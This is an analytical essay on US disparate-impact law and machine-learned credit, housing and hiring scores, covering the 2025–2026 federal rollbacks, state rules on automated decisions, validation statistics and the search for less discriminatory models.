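Near the threshold, people from B repay more reliably than people from A. The formula seems to score those from B too low, and it probably rejected others from B who were better risks than some of the people it accepted from A. The averages hide this because A has many more very safe borrowers. A claimant could argue that "similarly situated" means people with similar scores, and the defence would then fail on these figures. The wording would support that reading, but a lender would have cited HUD's own explanation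 against it.

The 2020 rule also made it harder for claimants to succeed. They had to allege at the outset that a policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". If the defendant then produced evidence of a valid interest, the claimant bore the burden of persuasion. On 25 October 2020, the day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended it, finding that HUD had not adequately justified changes that might severely weaken disparate-impact liability. No court applied the outcome prediction defence under the rule. The Biden administration restored the 2013 test in March 2023.

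### Executive Order 14281 and the proposed repeal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on 23 April 2025. It commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing this liability and review their regulations with a view to repeal. The order cannot amend a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out about Title VII. In practice, the order removes the government as a litigant and starts a series of rule changes.

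HUD's proposal came on 14 January 2026. HUD (2026) argues that its disparate-impact regulations are unnecessary, partly because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The proposal would delete the 2013 test without replacing it, which Williams (2026) of the National Low Income Housing Coalition points out is a different approach from the first Trump administration's. The outcome prediction defence would therefore not return either.

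HUD says the repeal would not change anyone's rights, and liability does come from the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015. But some courts have used the regulation to decide who must prove what, and without it each circuit will decide that for itself. HUD also describes its rules as presuming discrimination whenever outcomes vary, but the 2013 text requires the claimant to prove first that a particular practice caused a discriminatory effect.

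In August, HUD (2026) added a proposal to remove similar provisions from its rules for landlords and agencies that receive federal money, following a Justice Department change of December 2025. Comments closed on 9 October, according to the housing coalition NLIHC (2026). HUD does not appear to have finalised either proposal, so the 2013 test formally remains in force, though HUD has little interest in using it. *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework Under the Fair Housing Act* (2026), a notice from the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the department as giving fair lending enforcement a lower priority. Rejected tenants and borrowers can still sue directly in federal court, as can fair-housing organisations that a challenged practice has harmed.

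### Credit

For almost fifty years lenders were subject to a version of the Griggs test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by creditors on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under the Act, stated in Regulation B that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on Griggs and Albemarle. Under the official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a "legitimate business need" that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. In the commentary's example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but the lender could probably keep it if income at that level had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. Under another comment, neutral features in credit scoring systems were open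 to the same challenge.

The commentary was vaguer about the burden of proof. It mentioned that Congress had codified the burdens for employment cases in 1991, but the 1991 Act amended Title VII and did not change the credit statute. A lender could therefore argue that it only had to produce a business reason, as under Wards Cove, and that the claimant had to disprove it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, published a rule on 22 April 2026 that ended the effects test from 21 July. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Act does not mention effects and that the Federal Reserve had relied solely on legislative history. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply. Neutral criteria violate the regulation only if someone designed or applied them as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour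 a protected group.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in June and gave the textual argument in more detail, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Title VII and the age statute forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act has an "otherwise make unavailable" clause. The Supreme Court relied on those phrases each time it found disparate-impact liability in a statute that did not expressly provide for it. The credit statute has no such phrase and only forbids a creditor to "discriminate against" an applicant on the basis of a protected trait. The Office also disclosed that in 2018 it informally advised the CFPB that the effects test was a reasonable reading. It explained that the question then was whether the reading was reasonable, whereas after Loper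 Bright the question is which reading is best.

Opponents rely on the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which says that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices and names Griggs and Albemarle as guides, especially on burdens of proof. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) adds that Congress amended the Act many times without disturbing the test, and argues that Griggs dealt with the same "on the basis of" language. The argument from Griggs is weaker, because the clause at issue there also contained "otherwise adversely affect". The 1976 report is much better evidence of what Congress wanted, but a court that gives little weight to legislative history may not be persuaded by it.

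The rule leaves a gap for scores that nobody designed to discriminate. A lender that adds a feature because it screens out Black applicants is discriminating intentionally, as the Office of Legal Counsel accepts. But if the training program selects a feature because it predicts default, and the lender keeps it after its own tests show that it mostly hurts Black applicants, that is probably not intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of an effect, not merely in spite of it. The lender would then not need a business justification.

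Two lawsuits seek to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington in May 2026. BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both companies stand to lose business if lenders stop testing for disparities, which gives them a commercial interest in the result but may also help them show the concrete injury that a federal court requires. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither court seems to have ruled yet.

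The first suit also challenges the rulemaking procedure, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog for the lending industry, expects lower courts that reach the question to hold that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. It expects that argument to face difficulty in the Supreme Court, and suspects that the administration wants the case to go there. If the plaintiffs won on procedure alone, the rule would go back to the CFPB without a decision on whether the Act allows such claims.

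A complete win in court might not help people whom lenders reject in the meantime, because the Act protects creditors that act in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down. Claimants could answer that a rule removing a prohibition gives a lender nothing to conform to, but the risk of losing that argument will probably discourage some of them from suing. They can use the Fair Housing Act instead for mortgages and home-improvement loans, but they have no such federal alternative for car loans, credit cards, student loans and most business loans.

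The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines many smaller banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025 and now looks for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025), a notice to Oklahoma bankers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit statute against many non-bank lenders, followed other federal agencies in ending disparate-impact claims on 7 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It will no longer bring such claims "in any context", and it loosened three Biden-era settlements. It still intends to pursue intentional discrimination by lenders.

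The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that business necessity "often provides little protection" in practice. It cites a dissent by Justice Alito and an essay by the lawyer Alison Somin, who writes that cautious employers behave as if the defence did not exist. That may be true of employers who settle or change their practices early, but those who go to court have often won, as United Airlines, New York's transit authority and SEPTA did.

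The FTC's argument about measurement is stronger. Lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The estimates can be wrong about individuals, and errors that differ between groups can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Mortgage lenders collect race directly, so this problem mainly affects loans for which the Fair Housing Act is not available as an alternative.

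### Age

The age statute allows disparate-impact claims but gives employers a much easier defence. An employer may take an otherwise unlawful action if it is based on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a Mississippi city gave proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, to bring junior pay up to the regional average. Older officers generally had longer service and so got smaller raises. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute covers unintended effects but ruled for the city, since matching neighbouring employers was a reasonable aim. The Court added that the employer does not have to look for a way of reaching its goal that would hurt older workers less, so an age claim has no third step.

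*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) concerned layoffs based on a simple scoring system. Managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and how critical their skills were, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Court held that the employer must prove that its factors were reasonable, and that it bears the burden of persuasion as well as production. It also held that the business necessity test does not apply in age cases.

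The two decisions place a modest burden of proof on the employer. A résumé model that lowers the scores of people who last took a training course long ago would probably pass if recent training has some sensible connection to the work, even if an equally accurate model without that feature would reject far fewer people over 50. Under Title VII, the employer could lose because that alternative exists. An employer still has to explain the purpose of each important factor, which may be difficult if a model chose several hundred of them. In 2012 the EEOC listed considerations that bear on reasonableness, including whether the employer had assessed the effect on older workers and taken steps to reduce the harm. Bias testing can therefore help an employer's defence, although the statute does not require it.

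Job applicants may be unable to bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh Circuit in 2019 held that the Act's disparate-impact provision protects only employees. Hiring scores are used on applicants, so in Florida or Illinois this limit matters more than the defence. Courts in California have allowed applicants to bring such claims, which is one reason *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, is important.

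### State rules on automated decisions

State law does not depend on the federal agencies. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to NFHA (2026). New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May. Massachusetts had already obtained a settlement from the student lender Earnest over its underwriting model. A lender that drops its fair-lending tests because of the CFPB rule therefore still risks liability in every state with such a law.

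California has gone furthest in connecting bias testing to the defence. Its employment regulations on automated-decision systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, cover software that makes a decision about a worker or applicant or helps a person to make one. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations apply a strict form of business necessity, under which the practice must be necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business and must actually serve its purpose. The employer can still lose if an alternative would work equally well with less discriminatory impact. Evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. Courts may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded.

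Running a bias test does not give an employer immunity. If the test finds an impact ratio of 0.70 and the employer does nothing, the result helps the claimant prove the disparity and suggests that the employer ignored it. A bias test also does not measure whether the score predicts good work. It is mainly useful as evidence that the employer compared several models and chose one for good reasons, which is relevant to whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

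New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, in force since 15 December 2025, cover jobs, housing, credit and public accommodations such as shops. They therefore reach the car loans and credit cards that the CFPB rule affects, and they specifically discuss automated hiring tools. A defendant must prove that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, a test that closely follows HUD's 2013 wording. Bias testing would help a defendant most in arguing that no less discriminatory option would serve the same interest. It would help less in proving necessity, which requires evidence about the tool's purpose and performance.

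An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in a way that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected class. It also requires them to tell workers that they use it. The amendment does not mention business necessity, less discriminatory alternatives or bias testing. Illinois courts usually follow federal employment law when interpreting the Act, so they may well apply the Title VII defence, and testing would then matter as it does under Title VII. The amendment also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An employer that used them to predict commuting time would presumably argue that they were a proxy for distance, not race, and nobody yet knows how a court would separate the two.

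Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out regular impact assessments. The assessments would have given both sides of a discrimination case evidence about a score's effects and its alternatives. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining adverse ones, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review. It does not require bias tests, so testing will matter only through the state's ordinary discrimination law.

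Executive Order 14281 also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules or whether those rules are unconstitutional. The FTC's statement expressly leaves state law alone, and Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require something that it forbids. The constitutional argument is the more serious threat to state rules, because the equal protection guarantee binds the states as well as the federal government. If courts accept that disparate-impact liability pushes private companies to discriminate by race, the rules in California and New Jersey would be open to the same objection.

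## Showing that a score predicts what the business needs

A defendant who has to prove business necessity will normally offer validation evidence. Duke Power had never validated its tests, and the paper mill in Albemarle relied on a hurried, badly designed study and lost. The user of a machine-learned score starts from a better position, because its formula was chosen in training for predicting some outcome in past data. The defence then depends on whether that outcome is what the business needs and whether the prediction holds for current applicants.

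### Three kinds of validity

The federal agencies' Uniform Guidelines, which set the four-fifths threshold, also describe how to validate a hiring test. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can support the test with any of three kinds of study.

A criterion-related study tests whether people's scores predict a measure of how well they do the job, which psychologists call the criterion. United Airlines' figures on flying hours and training results were a rough version of this. A content validity study shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. The company that wrote New Haven's fire exams relied on content when it drew its questions from the department's training material. A construct validity study concerns a trait, such as patience, that the employer thinks the job requires. The employer has to show with data both that the test measures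 patience and that patient people do the work better. Corada's *Technical standards for construct validity studies* reprints the agencies' warning that this takes an "extensive and arduous effort".

Machine-learned scores are nearly always validated by criterion-related evidence. A résumé model does not test applicants on a sample of the work, and its several hundred features seldom measure a trait that anyone could name. But a vendor that markets a video-interview score as a measure of "adaptability" is making a construct claim, and an employer that repeated the claim in court would need evidence that the score measures adaptability and that adaptability matters to job performance.

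Under the Guidelines, the employer must review the job and choose criteria that represent important duties or results. It can use production rate, error rate, lateness, absence and length of service without a full review if it can show that they matter in its workplace. The relationship between score and criterion should generally be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### What a validity of 0.3 is worth

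Psychologists usually report the strength of that relationship as a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. They convert each person's score and performance into standard deviations above or below the mean, multiply the two numbers for each person, and average the products. At 0, the score has no straight-line relationship with performance, and at 1 it predicts performance perfectly. At 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. That is respectable for a hiring test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), estimated 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.42 for structured interviews.

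Take an invented call centre with 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs, so that the selection rate is 10%. Half of the applicants would do the job satisfactorily if hired, a share that psychologists call the base rate. Hiring at random would give the call centre about 50 satisfactory workers. If it hires the top 100 on a score with a validity of 0.3, about 71 will be satisfactory, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Taylor and Russell published tables of this calculation in 1939, and it shows how much the value of a score depends on the circumstances:

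| Base rate | Selection rate | Satisfactory, hired at random | Satisfactory, hired by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 92% |

An employer that takes nine applicants out of ten gains almost nothing from the score, so it would struggle to call the score necessary. The score becomes more useful as the employer becomes more selective, but the disparity between groups also widens. Suppose two groups of equal size apply, and one group's scores average half a standard deviation lower. If the call centre accepts half of all applicants, the impact ratio is about 0.67. If it accepts a tenth, the ratio falls to about 0.41.

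Under the Guidelines, a study that supports a pass mark may not be enough to support ranking applicants if ranking has a larger adverse impact. The agencies accept a cut-off higher than the job demands where people below it have little chance of selection anyway, but they expect the employer to consider how much adverse impact results. The employer with 2,000 résumés and time for 200 interviews therefore has a better answer than it had under Lanning, although it must still account for the size of the gap.

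Machine-learning developers more often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a satisfactory worker, above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three satisfactory workers scored 90, 70 and 60, and two unsatisfactory ones scored 80 and 50. The satisfactory worker has the higher score in four of the six possible pairings of a satisfactory worker with an unsatisfactory one, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. In the call-centre example, a validity of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

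An AUC counts every pair equally, including pairs in which both people scored far below the hiring threshold. A lawyer defending a particular threshold therefore needs to know how people just above it compare with people just below it, as in the SEPTA running cases. Two models with the same AUC can also reject different people, which matters in the search for less discriminatory alternatives.

Statistical significance is an even weaker guide to usefulness. In a study of 10,000 workers, a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it would improve the call centre's hiring by only one or two people in a hundred. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but the agencies said they would closely review cases where a large study finds a low correlation and the test has a large adverse impact.

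### A target that stands in badly for the need

A score can predict its target well and still not serve the business's stated purpose. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The software automatically picked out anyone in the top 3% of risk scores. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

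The developers had trained the software to predict medical costs, as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so the score made them look healthier than they were. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a validation study with cost as its criterion would have supported the software. When the researchers trained a new model to predict active chronic conditions instead, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%.

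Nobody argued business necessity in that case, but it shows why a claimant should get the defendant to commit to a need early. If the hospital says it needs to find the sickest patients, the software fails. If it says it needs to control spending, the software does quite well, and the claimant has to challenge the need itself or propose another practice. A lender can likewise choose to predict default or profit, and an employer can choose to predict good work, length of service, or which applicants its recruiters would have picked. A score that predicts the recruiters' picks reproduces their preferences and provides no evidence about the job.

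Performance ratings are harder to judge. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women in a department do satisfactory work, but their supervisors rate 60 men and only 45 women as satisfactory. A model trained on these ratings will tend to score women lower, using whatever features correlate with being a woman. The model will then look accurate when checked against the ratings, because both contain the same error, and more data won't reveal the problem. Under the Guidelines, employers should write careful instructions for raters, look for factors that unfairly alter any group's ratings, and keep test scores out of the judgments they use as criteria. An employer whose managers can see each new worker's hiring score has broken that last rule, since a manager may rate people partly by what the score led her to expect.

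Error rates and sales avoid some of this bias but not all. Sales depend on which territory a manager assigns. Women may leave a department early because of how their colleagues treat them, so length of service is a poor measure of how suitable they were.

### Outcomes for the people turned down

The lender example has so far assumed that we know whether every applicant would repay. In reality, the lender sees only the 5.0% default rate of the people it accepted, which does not show that the score was necessary. If the rejected applicants would also have defaulted at 5.0%, the score excluded people without reducing the default rate.

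The lender could find out by experiment. Suppose it lends to a random tenth of those it would otherwise reject:

| | Loans in the experiment | Defaults | Default rate | Default rate of people accepted normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 280 | 42 | 15% | 5% |
| Group B | 174 | 14 | 8% | 5% |
| Total | 454 | 56 | 12% | 5% |

The score clearly separates good risks from bad overall, which supports the lender's defence. But the rejected people from group B default far less often than the rejected people from group A, and chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 35. The lender accepted people from group A just above the threshold who defaulted 9% of the time, so it would struggle to explain why it needed to reject people from group B who default 8% of the time.

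Such experiments cost money, and the Guidelines do not require an employer to hire people just to make a study possible. Some lenders instead use credit records to see whether the applicants they rejected repaid loans from other lenders. Others estimate the missing outcomes with a model trained on the applicants they accepted, which assumes part of what the lender is trying to prove.

Missing outcomes can also hurt employers by making a useful score look weak. The call centre hired only its top 100 applicants, whose scores are all high and therefore close together. This narrow range reduces a validity of 0.3 among all applicants to about 0.13 among those hired. With 100 workers, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study would find a significant correlation only about one time in four, even though the score raises the share of satisfactory hires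 from 50% to 71%.

Psychologists correct for this restricted range with a formula, which raises the 0.13 back to 0.3. The formula assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among people who were not hired. In the lender's experiment, that assumption would have been wrong for one of the two groups. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often corrected too much, and they lowered the accepted figure for mental ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. An expert on either side can therefore change the figure substantially without making an arithmetical mistake.

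### Old evidence and other people's evidence

Validation also goes out of date. The Guidelines set no expiry date for a study and leave the employer to judge whether the job or the labour market has changed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) gives an example from Freelancer.com, where employers had been willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job. That premium disappeared after language models made tailored applications easy to write. A model that had learned from older applications to reward tailoring would have kept rewarding it.

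Developers can retrain the model, but a retrained model is arguably a new test that needs new evidence. The Guidelines let an employer keep using a test during a validity study if the employer already has substantial evidence that the test is valid. If the study does not show that the test is valid, the employer cannot use that permission as a defence.

Many employers buy their scores from a vendor that also supplies the validation. An employer can rely on someone else's criterion-related study only if the study meets the technical standards, if analyses of both jobs show that the workers studied did substantially the same work as the employer's own, and generally if the study also examined fairness to each significant group in the employer's labour market. The Guidelines do not accept sales literature, testimonials, the vendor's credentials or the number of other customers as substitutes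 for evidence, and the employer remains responsible if the vendor's study is inadequate.

Pooled studies show why the rule about similar work matters. Suppose a vendor reports an average validity of 0.25 across 20,000 workers at thirty companies. That average could combine 0.35 for 12,000 call-centre workers with 0.10 for 8,000 warehouse workers. A warehouse that bought the score because of the average would get less than half the advertised validity, and would find out only if the vendor reported separate figures for each job.

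Vendors have a good argument for relying on pooled studies, however. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1977 that much of the apparent variation in validity between workplaces is noise from small studies. If the true validity is 0.25, a study of 100 workers can easily find anything from 0.05 to 0.43. A pooled study is then better evidence than an employer's own small one, and always requiring local studies would produce a lot of bad statistics. The argument is strongest for a fixed test that asks everyone the same questions. It is weaker for a model that the vendor adjusts for each customer, because the pooled results then come from different tests.

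### Whether a correlation needs an explanation

In 2013 the chief scientist of Gild, a company that rated programmers for recruiters, told *The Atlantic* that liking a particular Japanese manga site was a solid predictor of coding ability. Suppose that is true, and that fewer women than men visit the site. An employer using the feature could show that it predicts coding ability but could not explain what it has to do with programming.

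Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), thought US law would usually accept such a feature. Courts and the Guidelines treat a practice as justified if it predicts results on the job, and developers design data mining to find predictive patterns. Unless the claimant has a practical way to show that the pattern is spurious, the employer wins. Barocas and Selbst considered this a serious weakness in the law, because a real correlation can still result from past discrimination by somebody else.

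Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that an employer should have to show that its model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful. If a correlation were enough, the employer would have hardly anything to prove, because a model consists of correlations. Kim's test would let a court examine errors and bias in the data behind the model.

The usual reply is that prediction is the business need. A lender wants its money back and does not have to know why people with older cars default more often. US credit rules have long reflected this view. Regulation B treats a scoring system as statistically sound if the lender derived it from data on good and bad borrowers, validated it by accepted methods and revalidates it periodically. Under its official commentary, lenders must disclose a reason such as the age of the car even if the applicant may not see how it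 relates to creditworthiness. The Guidelines are closer to this position than to Kim's, because they require a connection between the criterion and the job but no further explanation of a feature that predicts the criterion.

The reply seems right about what a lender wants, but the prediction is often less reliable than it implies. If a program searches 1,000 features that have no real connection to performance, about 50 of them will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The Guidelines warned about this in 1978 and recommended large samples or cross-validation, which means checking the formula on people whose data wasn't used to build it. Cross-validation catches chance patterns in the sample, but it doesn't show whether visiting the manga site will still predict coding ability once programmers hear that recruiters look for it.

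An explanation gives some reason to expect that a correlation will last and carry over to other applicants. It can't replace data, because a manager can make up a plausible story for almost any feature, as Duke Power's vice president did for the diploma. An employer that can't explain a feature could compensate by testing it often on new applicants. Courts might reasonably ask for either an explanation or frequent testing, and ask for more when the disparity is large.

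### Weak and strong business necessity

Validation measures how well a score predicts, not how much of a disparity comes from turning the score into a yes-or-no decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) studies that effect. In its simplest example, a company hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants in the last round. It trains a model that knows only each applicant's sex, so every woman gets a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. Two percentage points of that gap were already in the data, and the threshold added the other 98.

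Using sex as a feature would be disparate treatment, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. Plecko and Bareinboim extend it with a feature that a company might lawfully use, whether an applicant has a PhD. To use simple figures, suppose that 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have one, and that 60% of people with a PhD succeed in the job, compared with 10% of people without. Then 45% of the men and 35% of the women would succeed, a gap of 10 points. A company that hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of success will hire exactly the people with PhDs, and the selection rates will differ by 20 points.

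They frame the legal question in terms of the paths by which sex or race can influence a decision. The influence may be direct, run through something the trait affects, such as education, or come from a background factor associated with the trait. A court or someone else has to decide which paths serve a business need. Under weak business necessity, the score may pass on any difference in real outcomes along a justified path, but the threshold may not change that difference. Under strong business necessity, the threshold may also widen it. If a PhD is a justified requirement, the company can keep its 20-point gap under the strong version but only 10 points under the weak one.

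The company could meet the weak version with a lottery that accepts a random 60% of applicants with PhDs and 10% of those without. If equal numbers of men and women applied, the share of its hires who succeed would fall from 60% to 55%. The company would also turn away some people with a 60% chance of success while hiring others with a 10% chance, which a US court seems unlikely to require. The weak version is more useful as a diagnosis, because it can measure the problem the judges objected to in Lanning, where a cut-off treated people very differently although their ability to do the job might differ only slightly.

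Plecko and Bareinboim also provide an audit procedure that compares the effect along each path for the real outcome, the score and the final decision. They applied it to data on COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race had no statistically detectable direct effect on reoffending but did have one on the score, and the threshold had a pronounced effect along every path.

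The procedure needs a correct causal diagram and no hidden common causes. It also needs the right outcome, because under the paper's assumptions, a score that predicts the recorded outcome as well as possible reproduces the disparities in that outcome exactly. If the recorded outcome is a supervisor's biased rating, the audit will treat the bias as a real-world difference and allow the score to reproduce it.

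### The retreat from the Guidelines

The federal government is now withdrawing its instructions on validation. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel objected that the Guidelines make validation the main way to prove business necessity and then make it extremely burdensome. It counted 34 "essential" documentation items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A study that lacks one of them is incomplete unless the employer can justify the omission. The items include a full description of every criterion and how the employer measured it, the average and spread of the scores, and any statistical corrections. The Office argues that these demands discourage employers from trying new hiring methods and draw them into lawsuits over the quality of the study.

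That is a reasonable complaint on behalf of a small firm that gives a written test to thirty people. It is weaker for machine-learned scores, because the software that trains a model can calculate most of these statistics in seconds. The records are also useful, because nobody can check whether the call centre's correction was sound unless it writes down how it got from a correlation of 0.13 to one of 0.3. The Office's more basic objection, that an employer should not have to prove so much, depends on its lenient reading of business necessity.

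The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members include many of the people who carry out validation studies, had already opposed withdrawing the Guidelines in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025). The society argues that without them, "merit" will mean whatever an individual manager thinks it means. Its claim that validated selection can raise productivity by 20% to 50% is weaker, because the paper it cites, by Sackett and colleagues, is about validity and revised many earlier estimates downwards. The society would accept a modernised replacement, which is needed because the Guidelines refer employers to professional standards from 1974.

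The EEOC split the withdrawal into two parts, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It planned to rescind the validation instructions through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and to address the record-keeping duties in a separate proposal open to public comment. The EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rescission to the White House for review on 16 October. The government's online list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, still showed both as "Pending Review" in early December, so the EEOC has missed its November date and the Guidelines formally remain in place.

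The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). But it kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. A private employer that met the same requirement would have done much of what the Guidelines call for.

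The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American research and professional associations, no longer divide validity into three kinds. They call for whatever evidence and theory support a particular use of a score, including evidence from the test's content, its relationship to other measures and its consequences. In 2023 SIOP recommended that hiring assessments using AI produce fair, consistent scores that predict performance, that their content be clearly related to the job, and that developers document every step well enough for someone else to audit it. The job-relatedness recommendation goes further than the Guidelines do for criterion-related studies, and would probably rule out the manga site.

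These standards are likely to reach the courtroom through expert witnesses. A federal judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, and accepted professional practice is one of the things judges consider. The National Law Review calls it an open question whether courts will still find the Guidelines persuasive once they are gone. An employer that stops validating will have no study to show a judge who still finds them persuasive, and it cannot easily produce one later if it has discarded the scores and performance records.

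## Whether an equally accurate score could do less harm

A lender can prove that its score predicts default without showing that it needed that particular score, because another formula might predict default about as well and turn away fewer people from group B. A US claimant can raise that possibility at the third step of a claim, but few could do so when an alternative meant writing and validating another test. A computer can now train hundreds of alternative models on the same data at little cost.

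### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Many models can predict about equally well but decide differently about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. For example, if five men and five women apply for loans and three of each would repay, one model might accept all three of those men but only one of those women, while another accepts two of each. Both models make two mistakes in ten, so both are 80% accurate, but the impact ratio is 0.33 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

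Formally, let *F* be a class of models, such as all formulas that add up weighted features, and let *L* be a loss, which measures error, for example as the share of wrong decisions. Let *f\** be the model in *F* with the lowest loss, and let *ε* be a margin. The set of near-best models contains every *f* in *F* for which *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f\**) + *ε*. If the best formula misjudges 20% of applicants and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every formula in *F* that misjudges at most 21%. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

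*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a less discriminatory model with similar accuracy almost always exists. If a model is less accurate than its features allow, another model with similar accuracy will make its mistakes about different people. A developer who looks only at accuracy would pick the least discriminatory model only by luck.

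*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much decisions can change within the margin. It starts from the most accurate possible model, which accepts everyone with a better-than-even chance of a good outcome, and calculates how much accuracy is lost by reversing each decision. Reversing the decision on someone with a 52% chance of repaying loses 0.04 correct decisions on average, because the chance of being right falls from 52% to 48%. For someone with a 95% chance, the loss is 0.90. The margin therefore allows more reversals when they involve people close to 50%.

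Researchers used three public datasets to test whether reversing some of a model's decisions could remove the gap in selection rates between groups. On German credit records covering 1,000 people, and on 184,308 health records, this removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models picked at random from those with near-best accuracy usually had much larger gaps.

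A lender could not lawfully get all of this, because using a separate threshold for each group would be disparate treatment. The procedure in effect does that when it rejects the most doubtful accepted applicants in the better-off group and accepts the most promising rejected applicants in the worse-off one. A single formula that ignores group membership could achieve less, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no ordinary training method could produce some of the decision patterns in the set.

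The same work also found that, on average, a model within the two-point margin reversed 12% of the decisions in the German data, 7% in Adult and 5% in the health records. It is hard to call a rejection necessary if a similarly accurate model would have accepted the same person.

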